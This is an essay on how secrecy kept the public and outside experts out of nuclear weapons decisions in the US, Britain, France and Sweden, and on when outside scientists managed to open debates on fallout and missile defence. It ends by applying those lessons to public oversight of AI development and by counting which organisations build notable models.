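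Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign scientists already understood the basic physics. They thought lasting safety required an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on a city would make other countries slow to trust the United States when it proposed one. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, they thought early use made even less sense, because it would start the arms race before the United States had built up a stockpile.

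Because polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war, Franck and colleagues thought it "not at all certain" that an informed public would support being the first to use an atomic bomb. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb, then seek approval from the public and the United Nations before using it against Japan, but few people inside the project ever proposed consulting the public.

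Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. The scientific panel considered a demonstration but could think of none likely to end the war. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The public could read the report in early 1946, after a censor had edited it. The censor softened the scientists' statement that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone" and inked out one sentence elsewhere.

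Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went from Compton to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who kept it until August. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

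Officials later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates their jobs had ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used these lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't prove it.

Objectors were a minority even among the scientists who knew everything about the project. Galison and Bernstein (1989) found in *In Any Light* that virtually nobody in the project had challenged the building of the bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed its use on Japan. The physicist Hans Bethe testified in 1954 that only when the bomb fell "did we start thinking about the moral implications" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg, 2002). Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and had all the relevant facts, so secrecy can't fully explain why he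 and his colleagues argued so little. They had started out fearing a German bomb, and by the time that fear had gone they were close to finishing.

The public learned of the atomic bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima, and the United States dropped a second on Nagasaki three days later. Nobody outside the government could have influenced either attack, but Americans soon argued about who should control atomic energy in peacetime.

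### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer could keep adding more, so the bomb's power had no upper limit. President Truman apparently first heard of the Super in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

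Unlike in 1945, the government asked its experts whether to build the weapon at all, in this case the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and none would endorse a crash programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. The committee was also unsure whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. It warned that a weapon of that size could not be aimed only at military targets, so using it would go much further than using the atomic bomb in "exterminating civilian populations".

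A committee member, the physicist Lee DuBridge, made a rough comparison between the Super and atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy 100 times the area. Real targets were smaller than that, and about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. One Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium, a form of hydrogen, which would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore take the place of eight atomic bombs in production and do the work of thirty. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. Some of the inputs were secret, but any newspaper reader could have followed the calculation.

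Six members of the committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to do so only if other countries did the same. The two men thought such a pledge would be fairly safe even without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect a foreign test.

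Supporters of the hydrogen bomb also had serious arguments. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, doubted that moral scruples would restrain the Soviet government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and estimated that finding out whether one could be built would cost $100 million to $200 million. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no moral difference between burning a thousand square miles with one hydrogen bomb and burning them with 143 atomic bombs. After listening to Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could disarm a paranoid adversary by setting an example, a question Conant's side never really answered.

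The commissioners voted 3–2 against building the Super at that time, but all five considered public discussion of it inescapable, necessary and desirable (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Through their chairman, they told Truman that general discussion would give away no secrets because the principles were already so well known. The advisory committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement.

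Scientists' views on openness did not follow their views on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Bethe and Szilard opposed both the Super and a public debate about it. Bethe feared that a debate would push the Soviet Union into a race, and Szilard thought Americans were not yet ready to judge. Arthur Compton favoured the Super but called for a full public discussion, while his brother Karl, an adviser to the Defense Department, wanted both the bomb and secrecy.

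The secret came out by accident when a senator mentioned the Super on television, and on November 18 the Washington Post put the story on its front page. In response, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it in public. Newspapers and politicians still argued about whether to build it that January, but the people who had studied the question in most detail couldn't take part. Several of the prominent people who did speak, including the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, were pressing Truman to go ahead.

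Truman asked three men to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super: Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman. They met twice. Lilienthal opposed the Super but reluctantly joined the others in recommending it. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, and announced his decision the same day. His order to Lilienthal, described in *Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), also barred the release of any further official information without his approval. In March the commission forbade its employees and consultants to discuss even the unclassified technical side of the subject.

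The weapon did not exist yet, so the government could still have changed course. But the three men had recommended going at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted them to advise Truman to put off any decision on production, but he removed this advice when Johnson objected. Opponents of the decision now had almost no official facts to use. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, complained to Oppenheimer that misinformation ruled out "any sensible discussion". The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The government kept the advisory committee's report secret until 1974. After its release, the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right.

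**The Oppenheimer hearing.** In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his secret advice became part of the case against him. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that Oppenheimer had to concede he had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Rabi told the hearing board that a government that doesn't want a consultant's advice can simply stop consulting him.

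The board voted 2–1 against Oppenheimer, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission then voted 4–1 to withdraw his clearance, relying more on his left-wing associations and his false statements to security officers. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022.

Any adviser who followed the case could see that they might later lose their access and much of their career over unwelcome advice they had given in confidence at the government's request. It is hard to know how many kept quiet as a result, since people rarely write down the advice they decided not to give.

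The transcript has also distorted the history. Galison and Bernstein warn that relying on it makes the scientists look like two fixed camps. But Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on October 21, 1949, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the statement that nobody should ever build it. Experts were still changing their minds in the weeks when a public debate would have been most useful.

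### Britain: a bomb in 1947 and a warhead upgrade

In Britain, even most of the cabinet had no part in the decision to build an atomic bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers made it on January 8, 1947, in a committee called GEN 163. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of atomic plants a few months earlier. The physicist Patrick Blackett, the best-known scientific dissenter, sat on the government's advisory committee on atomic energy and had argued in writing against a British bomb. Attlee dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters. Dahl would have agreed that Blackett had no special authority in those matters, but neither did the officials whose advice Attlee took.

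Parliament found out sixteen months later, on May 12, 1948, when an MP asked about modern weapons and the defence minister replied that Britain was developing all types, including atomic ones. He declined to give details, and few people pressed him. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Winston Churchill, who had returned to power a year earlier, was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing. MPs could have cut off the money at any time before the test if they had known where it was in the accounts.

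The cost of Chevaline stayed hidden for longer. In the early 1970s, British officials feared that Soviet defences around Moscow could stop Britain's submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Governments of both parties then paid for Chevaline, a set of decoys and hardened warheads meant to get through those defences. Labour's manifesto for the October 1974 election renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that Chevaline was only an upgrade, but voters could not judge that argument because nobody had told them about the project.

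The Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, revealed the Chevaline project to the Commons on January 24, 1980. Its cost, estimated early on at £175 million, had reached about £1 billion, though inflation accounted for much of the rise. Two years later the Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending for the Commons, criticised ministers for not telling Parliament sooner. By then Chevaline was entering service and most of the money had been spent.

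Chevaline is a better example of harm from secrecy than the 1947 decision. An enemy might have gained something from knowing how the decoys worked, but it is hard to see how knowing the running cost would have helped it. The full cost of American nuclear weapons took even longer to appear. The government had still never added it up when, in 1998, Stephen Schwartz and colleagues at the Brookings Institution calculated that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion on the weapons since 1940, in 1996 dollars.

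### France

French leaders moved towards the bomb through a series of partial decisions. In the 1950s, officials at the atomic energy commission and in the armed forces kept the work going under a succession of short-lived governments. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist physicist and the commission's first scientific head, had refused to work on weapons for use against the Soviet Union, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France discussed a weapons programme with ministers and experts in December 1954. Félix Gaillard, a later prime minister, signed the order for a first test in April 1958, and Charles de Gaulle confirmed it when he took power soon afterwards. France exploded a bomb in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960.

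The National Assembly had its main confrontation over the nuclear force later that year, when the government proposed a military spending law. The government used a procedure under which a bill passes unless deputies vote to bring the government down, and its opponents didn't have enough votes to do that. Deputies who disliked the bomb but wanted de Gaulle's government to survive the Algerian war couldn't vote against the bomb without voting against the government.

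In *Repenser les choix nucléaires* (2022), Benoît Pelopidas, who founded a research programme on nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, disputes French politicians' frequent claim that the bomb is a matter of national consensus. He argues that leaders presented choices as settled when citizens had never seen the alternatives. In 2021 he and Sébastien Philippe used archives to argue that France's early nuclear forces could not reliably do what official doctrine required. If they are right, secrecy hid this weakness from French taxpayers as well as from Moscow. Thomas Fraise, who worked in the same programme, compared nuclear secrecy in Britain, France and Sweden and argued that it produced restricted democracies. Other historians may find it hard to check some of this work, because a 2008 French law permanently closes archives that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

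### Would open debate have changed anything?

The archives leave little doubt that these governments excluded people who had a right to be heard, but they are much weaker evidence that those people would have decided differently. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. When Truman announced the hydrogen bomb, many members of the House of Representatives cheered, and a poll taken that week found 73% in favour and 18% against. Galison and Bernstein call his decision "virtually inevitable", partly because he was worried about public and congressional opinion. Leaks before the decision had increased the pressure on him to build the bomb, so more openness might only have hurried him.

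The government had told the people who answered these polls very little. Americans polled in 1945 had just learned that the bomb existed and that the war was ending, so the result can't settle whether Franck and colleagues had guessed right about an informed public. The 1950 poll is a better clue. About half the respondents wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed in secret three months earlier. The public never learned that two Nobel laureates had offered the president this option and explained how the United States could detect cheating. Stalin might well have refused, or agreed and kept working in secret. But it was a real alternative with substantial public support, and hardly anyone outside the government knew enough to argue for it.

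It is also unclear whether nuclear weapons caused the exclusion. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb had remade the American presidency and created a state that depends on secrecy. In *Book Review*, the nuclear policy scholar Perkovich (2010) thought Wills focused too narrowly on the bomb, and suggested that the memory of Pearl Harbor and the contest with the Soviet Union would have been enough to concentrate power in the White House. He noted that presidents had used all the practices Wills disliked against terrorists, who had no nuclear weapons. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had already traced the growth of presidential war powers through conflicts long before 1945, in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973). Perkovich accepted that a five-minute launch decision is hard to reconcile with Congress's power to declare war. But nobody had to decide on the hydrogen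 bomb or Chevaline that quickly, and a frightened government might have handled any other expensive weapon in the same way. If so, a race with China could lead the United States to leave decisions about military AI to small groups, even if the technology itself didn't require it.

Sweden comes closest to showing how open debate can affect a nuclear decision. Its military commanders publicly asked for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and politicians, newspapers and campaigners argued about them for years. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats led much of the opposition. Support fell, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The debate was only part of the reason, because the bomb would have taken money from conventional forces and many officers expected American help in a war. The debate also wasn't fully open. The government had allowed research only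 into protection against nuclear attack, but its scientists also studied weapon design under this permission, and the public didn't learn how far they had gone until a journalist published the story in 1985.

*National Governance of Nuclear Weapons* (Born, 2007) describes how the US Congress refused to fund a new nuclear warhead that the Bush administration wanted for attacking buried targets. The administration had asked for the money openly, so members knew what they were voting on.

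## Archives: nuclear debates opened by outside scientists

Congress had changed or cut back nuclear plans in earlier decades too, after scientists outside the government took the argument to the public. Many of the relevant facts were secret then, but the scientists could argue some questions without them, and for others they measured what officials wouldn't tell them.

### Who should run atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

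In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft, to create an atomic energy commission. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb feared that the bill would leave the armed forces in charge of research. Scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere also wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

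In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and lobbied against the bill. According to the American Physical Society, Truman dropped it before the month ended. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill, which would put civilians in charge of atomic energy and have the government support "the dissemination of scientific and technical information" about it.

Congress could hardly dismiss these scientists as ignorant, and many were leaving the project for universities, so the Army no longer employed them. They could argue about whether generals should control research without revealing any secrets, and Smyth's history had already explained the basic physics. Groves had stopped Szilard's petition that summer by holding on to it, but he couldn't do that to a letter in a newspaper.

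The scientists won civilian control but lost the argument over secrecy. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress, and Groves was already complaining that McMahon's bill was weak on security. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, late changes added heavy penalties for passing on nuclear secrets, up to execution for the worst offenders.

The Act that Truman signed on August 1 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a category called Restricted Data. Restricted Data covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the commission cleared the data for publication. The born secret doctrine rests on this definition, which made no exception for data produced outside the government. Quist (2002), in a history of security classification, writes that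 no earlier American statute had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The campaign changed the law, but civilian control made less difference than the scientists had hoped. Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was furious with the commission by 1948. In a letter that Hewlett and Duncan quote in *Atomic Shield*, he blamed its failings on a fear of upsetting conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. Two years later, the civilian commission silenced its own consultants on the hydrogen bomb.

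### Fallout and the test ban, 1954 to 1963

On March 1, 1954, the United States conducted the Castle Bravo test, exploding a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Planners had expected a yield of six megatons, but it was 15. Fallout landed on inhabited islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders only after about two days. The government had meant to say very little about the test, but fallout had also landed on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, not to protect health.

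The secret became public when the boat reached port on March 14 with 23 contaminated men aboard. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) collects the documents. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the Japanese doctors what was in the radioactive ash. Its composition was made public anyway, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry explained to the American embassy that Japan had no atomic secrecy rules. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a largely misleading press conference, but he also alarmed people by telling reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

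Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, led the best-known protest. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries calling for an international agreement to stop testing. Pauling estimated that the tests up to then would eventually result in about a million children with serious defects and about two million embryonic and newborn deaths. The physicist Edward Teller replied in Life magazine that radiation from tests might even "be helpful", as quoted in History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). Intelligence agencies and congressional committees investigated Pauling and other critics.

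A lack of data, more than secrecy, made this dispute hard to settle. Pauling had to assume that even a tiny dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, and then add up that harm over the whole world and many generations. Nobody, with or without a security clearance, had good data on doses that small. But people could find out how much fallout children were absorbing.

In April 1958, scientists and other residents of St Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information to explain radiation to the public. That August, the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in Nature that researchers collect children's milk teeth and test them for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. Strontium-90 falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, some of it ends up in the children's teeth and bones. A tooth's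 crown hardly changes once it has formed, so it preserves a record of what the child absorbed in infancy.

The committee started its survey in December. Volunteers gave out forms through schools, libraries, dentists and drugstores, and children who sent in a tooth got a badge. The survey took in 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, and had about 300,000 by 1970. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the collection, reported on the first 20,439 teeth in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961). She concluded that teeth gave an accurate measure of the strontium-90 in bone.

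The laboratory work fell to dental researchers at Washington University. One of them, Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that a tooth's strontium-90 was proportional to the amount in milk:

tooth level = K × milk level

Both levels are amounts of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and K depends on the kind of tooth. In a bottle-fed child's incisor, about 32% of the crown forms before birth. During pregnancy the mother's whole diet has roughly 1.6 times the level in milk, and the fetus takes up about 0.18 of that. The other 68% forms after birth, when the baby lives on milk and takes up about 0.8 of its level. Adding the two parts, (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8), gives a K of about 0.64, and Rosenthal reports 0.63. In St Louis the milk level rose from almost nothing before 1950 to an average of 20 picocuries in early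 1964, and the level in incisors peaked at 10.6.

No step in this required a clearance, but the work wasn't wholly independent of the government. A federal dental institute gave the university $197,454 for it, and the committee also relied on soil and food readings that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Public Health Service had published. The volunteers were partly rediscovering what officials already knew, because the commission had a better source. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) describes how the commission had been measuring strontium-90 in bones from autopsies since the early 1950s, largely unknown to the public and without asking the American families.

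Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* credits the survey's early results with helping to persuade President Kennedy to negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. But the most striking result, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, can't have influenced anyone that year, because a child born in 1963 would not start losing teeth until about 1969. By 1963 the survey had found a smaller rise among children born in the 1950s, which Eric Reiss, a Washington University doctor, presented to the Senate in support of the treaty. Kennedy was already seeking a ban, and the Cuban missile crisis had given him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, another reason to reach one.

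Still, Kennedy did speak that July of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", as History News Network records, and the treaty addressed the problem the outsiders had publicised. It stopped most fallout, and strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years. But it allowed underground testing, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022) note that it did not slow the nuclear buildup.

### Missile defence, 1967 to 1972

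In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to stop a small attack by China. Hans Bethe had opposed such systems for years as a government adviser. He now wanted scientists outside government to be able to follow the argument, so he got the Defense Department's permission to use some previously classified material in a public talk. In March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, turned their talks into an article for Scientific American.

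They argued that an attacker could defeat the system cheaply. For example, if each warhead travelled with nine decoys that looked the same on radar, the defender would need ten interceptors to be sure of stopping the warhead. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, calls the article probably the most influential document in turning scientists against the ABM.

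Most other people became interested when they learned where the missiles would go. Eight of the first ten areas the Army announced were near big cities. Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, learned the exact sites in several of these areas by writing to local newspapers and city officials. Near Chicago, John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, read about a proposed site in his local paper. He and his colleagues spent two weeks reading congressional hearings and calling the Army with questions, then went to the press. On November 15, 1968, Chicagoans woke up to two-inch headlines about atomic missiles in the suburbs.

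Secrecy did not help the Army's case. At a briefing for officials, someone asked how far from Chicago the missiles could be without becoming less effective, and a colonel refused to answer "for security reasons". The Argonne physicists told reporters that anyone could work it out, since the Army had advertised the range of the main interceptor, about 400 miles. The Army also declined to send anyone to a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, because information about the sites was classified. Nearly 400 residents went, and all but about 25 voted against the site.

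Seattle scientists without access to secrets were able to check their conclusions through a colleague, Edward Stern, a university physicist who happened to have a clearance. Senator Henry Jackson, a strong supporter of the ABM, arranged a classified briefing for Stern. Stern couldn't repeat what he had heard, but he could tell his colleagues that their arguments were right.

Work on Sentinel stopped in February 1969. Two weeks later President Nixon moved the missiles away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and reassigned it to protect American missile silos. A Pentagon study of newspaper editorials found that papers that had supported Sentinel started to oppose it when protests "led by a group of nuclear physicists" began in Chicago. The study is good evidence of the physicists' influence, since the Pentagon had no reason to flatter them.

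The physicists succeeded partly by frightening people. Most of the physicists thought the arms race was much more dangerous than an accidental explosion in the suburbs, which they admitted was unlikely, but fear of an accident drew the crowds. They defended themselves by arguing that people who had to live with even a small chance of catastrophe should know about it and have a say.

The Senate then heard experts on both sides as it judged whether Safeguard would work. Opponents talked about decoys, vulnerable radars and the impossibility of a full test, while supporters talked about Soviet and Chinese missiles, so the two sides often didn't address each other's arguments. Missing facts also hurt the debate. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser and a leading critic, admitted in Time's *The ABM* that he and his allies lacked "vital data" on the attacking missiles and on the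 ABM's performance. He said they picked numbers that seemed reasonable and used them to make whatever point they wanted.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was sceptical for another reason. In *The Politics of ABM* (1969), he pointed out that longtime believers in nuclear deterrence were now challenging it to defend the ABM, while old critics of deterrence had become devoted to it. If people chose their theory to suit their side, the testimony may have changed few minds. But Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate that "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him, according to the Congressional Record.

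In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to go ahead, a defeat for the scientists who had opposed the system. But the administration had promised to build two sites and prove the technology before asking for more, and many senators were angry when it requested a third site and early work on five others the next year. In 1970 the Armed Services Committee refused four sites intended mainly to defend against China, and in 1971 it refused one for Washington, D.C. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress he had accepted the limit because he no longer believed Congress would ever fund the full system.

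Physicists returned to missile defence in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed shooting down Soviet missiles from space, possibly with lasers and particle beams. The American Physical Society set up a study group, which published its report in 1987 after seeing classified research and submitting its text for a security review. The group found that every candidate beam weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and quality, and that an informed decision would require at least another decade of research. It told the public this without revealing how any particular laser worked, but it depended on the government for access to the research and permission to publish.

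### *The Progressive* and the born secret doctrine, 1979

The scientists in the ABM debate had stayed within the secrecy rules, but The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, challenged them. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and in February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

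The lawyer James Goodale explained the government's theory in *‘Born Classified’* (1979). Under that theory, the government only had to show that the information fitted the definition in the Atomic Energy Act, and that the publishers had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country. It didn't have to show that anyone had ever classified the information, or that Morland had got it from a leak.

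The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to get a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused one against the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless blocked Morland's article in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He doubted that anyone could use it to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive lines of research. He reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful order against a magazine, but nobody could undo a thermonuclear war. He also found "no plausible reason" why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

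Experts disagreed about how secret the article's contents were. Bethe supported the government with a sworn statement that the main concepts were not in the public literature. Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory, took the magazine's side and believed that Bethe had signed the statement without knowing all the relevant facts. The two men debated the question in ten private letters. Morland writes in his introduction to the correspondence that outsiders didn't know the letters existed until 1999, so the public couldn't follow a debate between two of the people best able to judge the government's claim.

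The information spread beyond the government's control before the case was decided. Four Argonne physicists, among them George Stanford, who had campaigned against Sentinel, wrote to Senator John Glenn about the government's handling of the secret, and a student newspaper in Berkeley fought a separate order over publishing such material. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter describing the design, and the Madison Press Connection printed it in full on September 16. The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and Morland's article came out that autumn.

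No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, and the Supreme Court has never said whether the government can forbid a citizen to publish an idea he worked out himself. Warren was probably right that voters didn't need the design. The nuclear freeze movement, which drew huge crowds a few years later, wanted both superpowers to stop making and testing weapons, and its supporters did not need Morland's diagrams. But Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, also wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and they probably could not have shown this as well without publishing the supposed secret.

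The same question could arise with AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. But they expect courts to treat a ban on publishing such research as a prior restraint, and to presume it unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb met a similar test. A new way of training AI models would be a harder case, since researchers disagree about how dangerous the models are.

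### Why some debates opened and others didn't

The Progressive case was about what people may publish, but the other three led to decisions that we can compare with the closed ones.

| Decision | Could outsiders measure anything? | Could experts speak freely? | Was there an open vote? | Time for public debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | No | Yes, on policy | Yes, on the bill | 10 months |
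| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, fallout | Yes, at some personal risk | Yes, on the treaty | 9 years |
| Missile defence, 1969 | A little: sites and missile range | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes, on money | 2 years |
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | No | No | No, the money was hidden | None |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | No | No, after Truman's order | No | 10 weeks |
| Chevaline, 1970s | No | No | No, the money was hidden | None until 1980 |

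Six cases are too few to separate explanations that mostly occur together. They do show that outsiders can start a debate without measuring anything, as the scientists did in 1945. University jobs also seem less important than one might expect. Conant, Fermi and Rabi all held university posts when they opposed the hydrogen bomb, but none could make his case to the public. The Argonne physicists worked for an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory, yet they spoke at dozens of meetings as private citizens, some using their holidays to do so.

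Whether officials let people speak seems to have mattered more. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made Scientific American destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Bethe, a professor at Cornell. Eighteen years later, when he was still a professor there, the same magazine published his article on missile defence, including facts that the Pentagon had cleared for him.

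An open vote accompanied all three open debates and none of the closed ones. Such a vote gives campaigners a date and a list of people to persuade. It may also be partly a result of openness, since Congress can't debate spending it doesn't know about.

These cases are famous because outsiders had some success, so they make success look more common than it was. Luck also played a large part, since the Lucky Dragon could have been fishing somewhere else. Daniel Fink, one of the Pentagon officials behind the choice of city sites for Sentinel, later said he would never have allowed it if he had foreseen the outcry. If the sites had been remote, there might have been no national debate.

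A better test would compare weapons that the same critics opposed at the same time. In the late 1960s, many opponents of the ABM also opposed missiles with multiple warheads, which Dahl later cited as a planners' mistake. The critics had similar expertise in both debates and had to persuade the same Congress, but these warheads went into existing silos and submarines and didn't alarm suburban residents. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72–6 to ask for a halt to new strategic weapons on both sides. The resolution wasn't binding, and the Air Force began installing the new missiles that June. Scientific criticism wasn't enough by itself to stop them.

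### Which conditions AI meets

AI only partly meets the first condition, that outsiders can measure its effects. Testing a public chatbot is like collecting teeth in that anyone can do it and the company can't classify the results. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally or a targeting tool on a military network. They can count the dead after an airstrike, as Japanese doctors could examine the fishermen, but they can't tell from the ruins whether software picked the target.

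Independent AI experts are harder to find than independent nuclear experts were after 1945, when weapons scientists went back to universities, because many leading AI researchers have left universities for companies. The Argonne example suggests that employers' rules about speaking publicly may matter as much as where researchers work. Stern's briefing in Seattle would be easy to copy. A legislator could arrange for an outside researcher with a clearance to examine a classified system's test results and say publicly whether the critics were right.

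Congress votes on the Pentagon's AI budget, so it could hold a debate like the one on Safeguard if the budget listed the money for a particular system separately. Companies built frontier models with private money, and Congress never voted on whether they should. A data centre is the closest equivalent to a Sentinel site, since it takes up land and often needs local permission. A county board can discuss its noise and water use without secret information, but this may not lead the board to discuss what the models are for.

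Of the conditions that helped outside scientists open the nuclear debates, enough time is the one most lacking with AI. Opponents of Sentinel had 17 months between McNamara's announcement and the halt in construction, and the first sites were still years from completion. President Trump's order provides 30 days of early access, and only to the government. In that time, the Argonne group would barely have finished its reading and first round of village meetings. Rules about how the armed forces may use AI change more slowly than the models do, so outsiders have a better chance of influencing those rules than the release of any one model.

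## Counts and audits: who holds AI expertise and what developers disclose

Nobody has a list of the people who could competently judge a frontier model or a targeting system, so researchers count things that are easier to find, such as models, new doctorates and witnesses at congressional hearings. Their estimates of how concentrated expertise is depend a good deal on which of these they count.

### Who builds the models

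Companies build nearly all the AI models that specialists regard as important. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dataset of notable models, which its staff pick by hand for their performance, citations or historical importance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using a February 2026 copy of the dataset, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies, five to joint projects between companies and universities, one to a university working alone and two to other organisations. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Together, these three companies produced about 44% of the total.

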